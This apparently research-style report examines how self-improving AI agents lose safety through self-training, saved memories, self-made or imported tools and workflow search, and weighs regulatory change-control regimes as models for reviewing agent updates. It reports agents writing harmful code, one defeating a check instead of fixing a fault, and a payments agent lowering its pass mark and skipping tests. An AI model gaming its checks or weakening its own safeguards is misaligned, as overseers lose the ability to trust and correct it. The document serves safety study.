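In self-training, a model creates its own exercises, attempts them and updates its weights from the results. One method, Absolute Zero, has a single model alternate between setting coding tasks and solving them. Another, AgentGen, generates practice environments and planning tasks. Shao and colleagues ran standard safety tests on models before and after self-training with these methods, and every model became less safe. They also ran Absolute Zero on two models for 200 steps, testing every ten steps, and safety declined gradually.

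A third system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising the steps where it recently failed. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but the retrained one did neither.

The decline occurred even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering out harmful examples would not have prevented it. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered about three percentage points in a model with 7 billion parameters, but did not return it to its starting level.

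Part of this loss may have little to do with self-improvement. Gong and colleagues point out that seemingly harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. A before-and-after comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the model choosing its own training data.

#### Accumulating memories

An agent's safeguards can also weaken while its weights stay the same. SE-Agent is a coding agent that saves summaries of the strategies it used on earlier problems. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and then, with those summaries in its context, asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered that share to 13.1%.

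A second experiment tested whether agents learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In each of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the agent received hand-written records of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that undermined the user's or the business's interests in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, no model did so in any case. The same kind of instruction reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

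The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had started to associate refunds with good ratings. A review at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. This was one simulated scenario, but it suggests that a single saved experience can matter more than the number of rounds since the last check.

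#### Making and adopting tools

An agent may write a tool for a harmless job and later reuse it where mistakes are dangerous. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first built a tool for unpacking archive files, then had to unpack an archive that might contain a path to the computer's password file. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely.

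In slightly more than half of those failures, the tool itself was flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check. A scan of each new tool would miss the second kind of failure. The researchers therefore proposed both scanning tools before the agent saves them and having another model check each later use, but they didn't test this.

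Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. To test this, the researchers inserted malicious code into eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the samples. Explicitly instructing it to assess each project's safety raised its refusals to 69.0%. Every sample was malicious, so the test doesn't show how many safe projects the instruction would lead an agent to reject.

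#### Optimising the workflow

AFlow is a program that searches for a better workflow, or sequence of steps, by trying variations and measuring the results. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 iterations on coding problems, starting from a single step that generated an answer. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and then selected one.

The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing in that design looks dangerous. The selecting step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. In one case, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server instead of code that only printed text to simulate this. Adding a safety instruction to the selecting step reduced the success rate to 77.5%. The starting agent already complied with most harmful requests, so the experiment shows that weak safeguards got weaker but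 doesn't show whether strong ones would fail.

### The same tests on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., February 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The results show that the effects extend to newer models, but this isn't an independent replication because the work, like much of the original study, came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and involved some of the same researchers.

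The table gives the average share of unsafe responses in the memory test, calculated from the results for each model. Lower is safer here.

| Area | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The effect was largest in customer service, where most models went from giving no unsafe responses to giving only unsafe ones. The sales results are harder to interpret. The original study found no unsafe responses without memory, but ten of the 11 newer models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of the sales cases even without it, so memory can't explain those responses. Each area also had only about ten cases, so one response could change a model's score by about ten percentage points.

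Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any area, with or without memory, so misevolution of this kind isn't inevitable. The reminder helped less than it had in the original study, lowering the overall average rate of unsafe responses from 66% to 53%. In sales, it eliminated unsafe responses from GPT-5.2 but raised the rate by 20 percentage points for Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS.

In the tool tests, reusing a self-made tool led to unsafe results in 24% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, with the other models in between. Every model accepted malicious outside code in at least 82% of cases. A reminder to treat tools as potentially unsafe cut this rate to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but hardly changed it for Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS.

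Claude's results show why a developer should test each route separately. It scored perfectly on memory but reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases, with or without the reminder.

Liu and colleagues report that both tool rates were zero before self-evolution. This is a weak baseline, because an agent that can't save tools can't fail by reusing them. A better comparison would be an agent that writes a new tool for the second task, since the new tool might contain the same flaw.

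### A coding agent that rewrote its own code

Persistent updates can also make an agent more capable. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change to itself on coding problems instead.

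The system begins with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it still works and can edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

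After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents in the SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and its weights never changed. The gains came from changes to the harness, such as a more precise editing tool and a procedure that made several attempts and had a model choose the best.

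Those changes also helped a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench problems with the original harness and 59.5% with the improved one. An improvement that an agent finds with one model may therefore help even more after a model upgrade. Zhang and colleagues knew about the gain because they measured it. A developer who tested only new weights would have missed it, as with the harness gains on ARC-AGI-3.

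The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored changes to their code, and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. In one experiment, however, an agent scored well by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault. The main benchmarks measured coding ability but did not test whether the agents would refuse harmful requests. This omission matters because one of the system's useful discoveries was to choose among several attempts, which resembles the step that made AFlow's workflow less safe. Zhang and colleagues warn that misalignment could grow over successive generations if the benchmark leaves out safety.

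#### What later systems have added

Later systems can change more of themselves, or do it sooner. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent and its descendants (a clade) are as a group. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem, so there may be no chance for anyone to review a change before the agent first uses it.

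The self-editing system in *Hyperagents*, which builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, added persistent memory and performance tracking to its own update procedure. When the researchers moved the improved procedure from paper review and robotics to grading mathematics solutions, it still produced better agents. Although the new system was not designed specifically for coding, it improved about as much on the Polyglot coding benchmark as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

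The researchers kept the evaluation method fixed and, in their main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They say the results don't establish that improvement accelerates itself. But the case shows that an agent can improve how it makes later changes, and a reviewer who examined only its task performance might not notice.

### Why selection can favour risky updates

An agent doesn't need to propose increasingly dangerous updates to become more dangerous. It may propose the same mixture of safe and risky updates each time and keep the risky ones because they score better. Gong and colleagues measure this effect by comparing the average risk of the candidates before and after selection:

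$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the rate of harmful actions if the agent adopts candidate $k$, $q_k$ is the candidate's share of the proposals, and $p_k$ is its share after selection. A positive result means selection favours riskier updates.

In their illustration, the agent proposes two updates in equal proportion. One leads to harmful actions at a rate of 0.10 and the other at a rate of 0.30, so the average for the proposals is 0.20. If the evaluator always picks the second update, the calculation is:

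$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = 0.30 - (0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.30) = 0.10$$

Selection has raised the expected rate of harm by ten percentage points. If the evaluator had always picked the first update, selection would have lowered the rate by the same amount. These numbers are invented, but the permission-bypassing skill described earlier shows how selection could increase harm, since an evaluator that counts only completed tasks would prefer that skill every time. Selection doesn't always increase harm, and Chen and colleagues say that usefulness and safety need not conflict.

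To measure the shift, developers need to keep the rejected candidates and test them under the same conditions as the accepted ones. The AFlow experiment compared only the first workflow with the last, so it can't show whether most of the proposed workflows were unsafe or whether the search selected the unsafe ones.

### When the evaluator changes too

The increase in risk can go unrecorded if the evaluator changes along with the agent. Some systems use a model's own judgments as feedback for improving it, and a developer might revise an evaluator using outputs that the evaluator has already accepted. If those outputs share a fault, the revised evaluator may learn to treat the fault as normal. Gong and colleagues use the term "evaluator drift" for a change in the criteria for judging updates.

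A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead a developer. The table gives the rate of harmful actions each evaluator reports for each version of an agent.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Old evaluator** | 20% | 30% |
| **Revised evaluator** | 10% | 15% |

A developer who always uses the latest evaluator would record 20% for the old agent and 15% for the new one, which looks like an improvement. But the new agent does worse than the old one under either evaluator, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the more lenient standard.

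A stricter evaluator can cause the opposite error by reporting more harm from an agent that hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues recommend rescoring saved versions of the agent with different versions of the evaluator, and comparing successive agents under one fixed reference. However, a fixed reference may not cover new kinds of failure. Developers can add new tests, but they need to keep the old ones and run both on some of the same versions of the agent. Otherwise, they won't know whether a difference in results comes from the agent or the tests.

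A second model may not be an independent check, because evaluators trained on similar data may miss the same problems. Studies of model judges have found that they can favour an answer for its position, length or style.

The case for evaluator drift still rests more on this reasoning than on measurements of self-improving agents. The misevolution studies used set benchmarks to test behaviour before and after adaptation, and Hyperagents kept its evaluation method fixed. Those choices made the results easier to interpret, but they also prevented the studies from measuring evaluator drift.

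### Restoring instructions may not restore behaviour

If an update does make an agent worse, the obvious response is to undo it. Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's visible instructions also restores its behaviour. The original instructions asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. The edited ones asked for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. There were four conditions:

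- **Original:** the original instructions, with no saved memories.
- **Edited:** the edited instructions, with no saved memories.
- **Edited with memory:** the edited instructions, plus memories from repeated interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence.
- **Restored:** the original instructions again, with those memories still in place.

Each version answered five ambiguous questions about workplace decisions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment or whether to approve a vendor's contract. A second model scored how strongly each answer showed the concise, decisive style. The original agent averaged 2.0 and both edited versions averaged 7.0. After Tallam restored the instructions, the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the shift that survived was therefore

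$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The restored agent also followed its instructions less well. Its answers scored 3.6 for matching the instructions in force, compared with 7.0 in the other three conditions. An engineer who compared the instruction file with the approved version would have found no difference, although the agent behaved quite differently.

The experiment was very small, with only five hand-written tasks, so 0.68 shouldn't be read as the usual share of a change that survives rollback. It tested one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the related GPT-4.1 as judge, and both are now old. The agent may also have been using its memory as intended, by respecting users' recorded preference for quick, confident answers. With the same users, an agent that kept its original instructions throughout might have moved in the same direction.

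Tallam's follow-up tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured differences between answers without using a model as judge. By the more reliable of its two measures, agents with restored instructions but uncleared memory were on average about 0.8 times as far from the original as the edited agents with memory. But the memory consisted of 50 generic technical questions and answers fixed in advance, and the extra text alone could have changed the agents' answers. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't identify memory as the cause. It had no condition that both restored the instructions and cleared the memory.

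Even so, the main experiment is a good reason to test an agent after rollback rather than assume its old behaviour has returned. Little research addresses whether such repairs last. A survey by Chen and colleagues, which draws on 683 papers, found little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad update, or on what happens when the agent resumes learning.

### How often do updates do harm?

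Some persistent updates make an agent safer, even when nobody planned them. Liu and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw keeps its core instructions in a file that the agent can edit, and some agents rewrote this file after reading other agents' posts. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested each against 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. For all four models, the attacks succeeded less often with the rewritten file than with the original. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

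The improvement may reflect what the agents happened to read. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness, and the researchers suspect that people heavily influenced the forum's content. The same process might have changed agents for the worse on a forum full of bad advice. The smallest improvements amounted to a single attack out of 30. OpenClaw stored what it learned in six different forms, including notes, logs, skills and code, so a reviewer who watched only the instruction file would have missed many of the changes.

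The harmful results come from artificial conditions too. In the main memory test, researchers wrote the misleading experiences themselves, and in the test of outside tools, every project contained malware. SE-Agent learned for only three rounds, and AFlow ran for only 20 iterations. Tests like these can show whether a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary work. Most saved updates may be as harmless as a better file editor or a note about a project's layout.

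Running two copies of the same agent on realistic work for months, with only one allowed to save updates, would give a fairer estimate. Gong and colleagues propose this kind of comparison, with copies that start from matched configurations and face the same external evaluator. If the copy that learned became more useful and refused harmful requests just as often, there would be much less reason for concern about ordinary updates. If it refused them less often, the developer could switch off memory, tools and retraining one at a time to find the cause.

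## How do other fields separate routine changes from major ones?

No one has run a trial like that yet, but developers still have to decide which updates to review. Older regulated fields have faced the same choice for decades. Nuclear plants replace pumps, makers of medical software retrain their models, and banks adjust the formulas they use to predict defaults. Having a regulator review every change would be unworkable, but leaving every change to the operator would be risky. The rules in these fields differ in how they sort changes and who sorts them.

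### Nuclear plants: the operator screens each change

A US nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its safety analysis report describes the plant, the accidents that might happen there and the calculations showing that it could withstand them. 10 CFR 50.59, reproduced in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sets out when the operator may depart from that description without asking the NRC first.

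The rule starts by narrowing what counts as a change. A modification, addition or removal counts only if it affects a function the design relies on, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting a corridor would normally drop out here. The operator then checks what remains against eight criteria, and needs a licence amendment before going ahead if the change would do any of the following:

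- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident already in the report happens, or in how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
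- depart from the method of evaluation behind the plant's safety case.

The operator also needs an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence. If no amendment is needed, the operator can make the change, but it must keep a written record of why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The operator therefore decides which changes are major, and the NRC reviews only those in advance.

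The criterion about methods of evaluation is the most useful one for AI agents. An operator may alter part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and may switch to another method if the NRC has approved it for that use. This prevents the operator from making a change look safe by choosing an easier analysis. The payments agent did something similar in round 9, when it lowered the pass mark after its fix fell short. Under an equivalent rule for agents, raising the pass mark could be routine, but lowering it would need outside approval. Giving an agent production credentials would fall under the criterion about new types of accident, because the agent could then misdirect real money, which it can't do in a test environment.

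#### When small changes add up

The allowance for minimal increases dates from a 1999 revision. Before that, an operator needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". An NRC staff paper (1999) describes the proposal to drop that term and allow small increases in risk.

One draft defined an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the plant's calculated value and the regulatory guideline, with a further cap for particular accidents. An advisory committee to the NRC said the 10% figure was not sufficiently justified, even though the staff and the industry agreed on it. The committee also wanted a fuller discussion of incremental changes.

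A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an operator makes ten changes in a row, each using the full 10% of whatever gap is left, and no other cap applies. The share of the original gap that remains is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Ten changes that each counted as minimal would have used up 65% of the margin.

This can happen because, under the rule, an operator evaluates each new change as if the safety report already included the changes it has made on its own authority since the last update. This lets the operator judge the new change against the plant as it now stands and spot a clash with an earlier one. But the plant can also drift steadily further from the version the NRC last approved. The barrier limits and technical specifications restrain this drift, because the operator can't alter them without approval, however small the change.

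An agent that updates itself every night has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Comparing each version with the previous one would catch a sudden change but could miss a gradual one, so a developer would also need fixed limits or a comparison with the approved baseline.

Since June 2026, the NRC has let nuclear operators use an industry method based on risk information instead of the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

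### Medical devices: approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leaves minor changes to the manufacturer. For most devices on the market, the manufacturer must file a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. This rule is awkward for AI software because each retraining may both improve the product and count as a significant change.

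In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer then needs no new submission for any change that follows the plan.

The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for a plan in three parts. An invented product, software that flags possible fractures on X-rays, shows what each part does:

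- **The description of modifications** names the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from two new scanners. It also states whether updates will be automatic and whether every device will receive the same one.
- **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It might require the new version to find at least as many fractures as the old one in every age group. A version that fails stays unreleased.
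- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another.

The FDA agrees once to the boundary between routine and major changes, and the manufacturer applies it to each update. A change outside the agreed plan is subject to the ordinary rule. Changing the plan itself generally also requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't loosen the protocol just because an update failed it.

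Caption Guidance, which uses AI to guide medical staff as they capture ultrasound images of the heart, was an early example of a product with a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and highlighted the manufacturer's use of the plan in its 2021 action plan for AI software. This approach suits Caption Guidance because the software has one narrow job. The manufacturer can improve the algorithm without changing its intended use, and can judge each new version by the quality of the images.

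Section 515C also fixes the baseline for comparing new devices with older ones. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA originally cleared or approved. This prevents a series of planned updates to one product from gradually lowering the standard for the next.

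### The EU AI Act: was the change planned, and what does it affect?

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A later "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment.

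Article 3 of the EU AI Act counts a change as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

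The AI Act's list of future changes resembles the plan that manufacturers submit to the FDA, but the check on it can be much weaker. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the first assessment themselves, so a provider may be the only one to judge whether its list is acceptable, and a vague list could exempt many changes from a new assessment.

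Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. If a bank bought an agent for assessing loans and then let the agent rewrite its own criteria, the bank could become the provider.

None of this has been tested much in practice, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

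#### A compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models inside agents. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider itself. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the threshold would be $10^{25}$. A company that crosses it has to meet the provider's duties only for its modification.

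A training-compute threshold is easy to apply, but it would miss most changes to an agent. Saving a memory, editing a prompt or adding a tool uses no training compute. The harness change that raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points used none either. The Commission wrote the threshold to settle who has to document a model, and it would be a poor test of whether a change is dangerous.

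### Banks: a principle without a threshold

Banks use models to set credit limits, value investments and estimate losses. The current US interagency guidance is dated 17 April 2026 and replaced guidance from 2011. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. A model that covers a large loan portfolio or helps the bank meet regulatory requirements deserves closer scrutiny than one used for a minor internal forecast.

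The guidance defines a material model but gives no test for a material change. It says that the timing and nature of validation depend on several factors, including the frequency and scope of model changes. It also says that a bank should consider further analysis before extending a model to a new use. Each bank has to write its own rule from this. The same adjustment could be routine in a staffing forecast and major in a model that decides who gets a mortgage.

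The guidance is more specific about who should question a model. It calls for "effective challenge" from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get the model changed. But it sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and changing too fast, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their existing risk practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a forthcoming request for information on the subject.

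On 4 November 2026 the OCC went further and issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deployment and after a material change a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, which systems it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may also reassess the agent's risk at those points, considering factors such as its autonomy, permissions and whether its actions are reversible.

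The framework ties risk to consequences rather than technical sophistication. In the OCC's (2026) example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) concludes from this that a change in an agent's authority can materially alter its risk even if the model stays the same. A bank that followed this reasoning would treat giving the payments agent production credentials as a material change.

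This partly fills the gap that *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* identified, but it falls short of a system of change control. The framework creates no requirements, and Steptoe notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

#### A proposal to treat a prompt edit as a model change

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) proposes much stricter rules for financial institutions. Any edit to an agent's system prompt would count as a "model change event", and the agent would have to pass validation again before it could run. A registry of approved prompts would reveal unapproved edits. A new version of the underlying model would also suspend the agent, even if an outside supplier made the change, and agents in the two higher-risk tiers couldn't obtain a waiver.

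The proposal treats changes to an agent's instructions as seriously as changes to its weights, which the evidence on goal drift and misevolution supports. But its inventory of an agent includes the model, the tools, the system prompt and the other agents it depends on, but not memory. Saving a lesson to memory therefore wouldn't count as a change event, even though saved experience alone made agents much less safe in tests by Shao and colleagues. The proposal's separate monitor of an agent's written reasoning might detect the effect afterwards.

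Validation would also take a lot of human work for an agent that often edits its own prompt. The highest tier requires at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning, and people must annotate at least 10% of them. If the agent revised its prompt every night, the validation team would have to annotate at least 50 samples every day.

The depth of validation depends on a risk score:

$$R = 0.6(I \times A) + 0.4T$$

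Here $I$ is the worst harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10, and $A$ is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5. $T$ is a count of the agent's tools that gives dangerous ones more weight, up to a maximum of 20. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 1, the riskiest, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3.

Suppose the payments agent starts with $I = 3$ and $A = 3$, since an engineer reads its log once a day. Its two tools, which can write to the repository and the test environment, have a weight of 2.5 each, so $T = 5$ and the score is 7.4. Access to live payments is an irreversible tool with a weight of 5, which raises $T$ to 10:

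$$R = 0.6(3 \times 3) + 0.4 \times 10 = 9.4$$

The agent can now move real money but is still in the lowest-risk tier. If someone also raised $I$ to 9, the score would be 20.2 and the agent would move up to Tier 2. Narayanan and Nagaraj capped the tool score so that an agent with 60 harmless read-only tools wouldn't look dangerous. As a result, even an irreversible tool adds at most two points. That can move an agent already close to a boundary into a riskier tier, but an agent further below the boundary stays in its current tier unless a person also raises its impact or autonomy score.

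The framework was tested only in a simulation of 17 invented agents, with synthetic data and no language model. One agent was made to fail, and seven were given artificial drift. The monitor flagged all seven and none of the other ten. This confirms that the calculations work as designed, but it doesn't show whether validation after prompt edits would catch the harmful ones.

### Advance approval or case-by-case screening?

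| System | Sorting test | Who applies it | Routine change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Eight criteria, plus the technical specifications | The operator | Goes ahead with a written justification | Needs a licence amendment first |
| FDA change control plans | Whether the change follows the authorised plan | The manufacturer | Goes ahead if it passes the protocol | Returns to the ordinary rule, and may need a new submission |
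| EU AI Act | Whether an unplanned change affects compliance or purpose | The provider | Needs no new assessment | Needs a new conformity assessment |
| US bank guidance | The bank's own policy, based on purpose and exposure | The bank | Continues under monitoring | Bank decides how far to revalidate |

Advance approval puts most of the work at the beginning. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make ten updates with no more regulatory effort than one. But the plan can cover only changes that somebody could describe beforehand. Screening needs less foresight, because an operator can ask whether an unanticipated change would make a new type of accident possible. However, the operator has to evaluate each change separately.

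A plan that is too broad lets in every bad change that fits it, while a poor screening decision lets in only one. But screening depends on people staying careful over many decisions, and the studies of permission prompts suggest that they often don't.

### How well would these rules work for agents?

An agent that changes every day would overwhelm any system that requires a person to evaluate each change in writing. Approving some kinds of changes in advance is more promising. The payments company could decide once that its agent may save skills that use existing tools, provided they don't affect testing and pass a set of checks the agent can't edit. This rule would automatically allow a skill for formatting dates, but not the skill from round 6, which skips tests.

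Even a good protocol becomes less reassuring as the number of updates grows. Suppose it wrongly passes 2% of harmful updates. A manufacturer that proposes one harmful update in a year has a 2% chance of releasing it. If an agent proposes 100, and each has the same independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A protocol strict enough for yearly updates may therefore be too lax for nightly ones. Reusing the same tests would weaken the protocol further if the agent could learn from the results which changes pass.

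Unpredictability is harder to deal with, because the FDA expects a manufacturer to name specific modifications and nobody can say what skill a general-purpose agent will write next month. A developer could instead limit which parts of the system an update may change, excluding the evaluator and permissions whatever the new skill does. But an update could stay within those limits and still have unexpected effects. For example, the lesson about refunds that made the simulated customer-service agent less safe was an ordinary entry in its memory.

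Nuclear screening handles surprises better, but only because each plant has a safety analysis that covers the accidents already considered, so an operator can tell when one is new. Most agents have nothing comparable. A developer borrowing the nuclear criteria would first have to write down the worst things the agent could do, what prevents each of them, and the evidence that the prevention works. Recording an agent's permitted actions and the conditions for suspending it, as the OCC suggests banks do, would be a modest start.

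An agent's ability to propose its own changes is the hardest feature to accommodate. In the older systems, an organisation with legal responsibilities proposes changes. A nuclear operator may judge its own minor changes, but it must record its reasoning and could lose its licence. An agent faces no such requirement or penalty, and the faulty reasoning that led it to lower a pass mark could also lead it to classify the edit as routine. The agent could still draft the evaluation, since it knows what it changed, but a person or a separate program that the agent can't alter should classify the change.

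The banks' idea of effective challenge is a useful standard for that reviewer. A second AI model may have the expertise, but it may miss the same problems as the first, and it has no authority unless the harness lets it block a change. The engineer who reads the payments agent's summary has both independence and authority, but reads it in the morning, when the lower pass mark has already been in effect for hours.

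All these rules also depend on somebody being able to identify a change. An agent's goals may drift without any edit, and when a summary drops an instruction, nobody has proposed that change. Of the four systems, bank guidance addresses this problem most directly, because it calls for continuing checks that a model still performs as expected even when nobody has changed it.

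## How can a structural change be detected, reviewed and undone?

Bank guidance calls for continuing checks, which are one part of a longer procedure. A developer first needs a record of the whole agent and a way to detect any difference from it. Each structural change then needs a review before it takes effect, a gradual release and a way to undo it. Most of these controls come from ordinary software engineering, and researchers have tested only a few of them on agents that change themselves.

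| Step | Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Versioned record, checked each time the agent runs | Proposed |
| Detect | Drift scores | One experiment without a comparison group, and one simulation |
| Detect | Comparison with the approved baseline | Part of both drift scores, but its benefit is unmeasured |
| Review | Limits on what the agent may edit | In products, but their benefit is unmeasured |
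| Review | Tests on tasks the agent hasn't seen | Recommended, but most evaluations still score single tasks |
| Review | Independent audit | Tested on safety tools that agents wrote |
| Review | Human approval of memories and skills | In one product, but its benefit is unmeasured |
| Release | Old and new versions running side by side | In use at Anthropic, for reliability |
| Undo | Rollback | Tested, with frequent failures |
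| Undo | Repair of whatever came from a bad update | Proposed |

### A record of the whole agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that scans an agent's configuration files after every committed change and also on a schedule. It records the model and its version, the tools, any other agents the agent depends on, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the system prompt. Each time the agent runs, the software compares the hash of the prompt in use with the registered one. If they differ, it alerts staff and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

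The proposal applies this check to prompts, but it would work equally well for skills, permission settings and the evaluator's files. It requires few resources and detects any edit to a file it covers. However, it flags a corrected typo the same way as a new goal, so someone still has to classify the change.

Hashes are less useful for memory, because an agent that saves notes every night would set off the alarm every night. Memory needs a record of each entry instead. Gong and colleagues propose linking every accepted update to its source, the test evidence, whoever verified it, any change in permissions, and whatever later depends on it. For the skill from round 6, that record would point to the test runs that prompted it and to every fix that passed while the skill was skipping tests.

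The harness should write this record, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. Narayanan and Nagaraj want a log that nobody can change without being noticed and that risk staff can read without going through the business unit that runs the agent. They recommend the registry and the log but test neither.

### Measuring drift when nobody has edited anything

A file comparison can't detect a change in behaviour that leaves the files alone. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, a paper from March 2026 on keeping AI systems aligned as they improve themselves, propose a score for such changes. In each cycle, a model answers a question, software evaluates the answer, and the feedback goes into a prompt for the next attempt. The Goal Drift Index (GDI) then measures how far the current answer has moved from the first one:

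$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,d_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,d_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,d_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,d_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

- $d_{\text{meaning}}$ is the distance between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
- $d_{\text{distribution}}$ measures how far the recent answers have moved as a group.
- $d_{\text{structure}}$ compares features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks.
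- $d_{\text{vocabulary}}$ compares how often each word appears.

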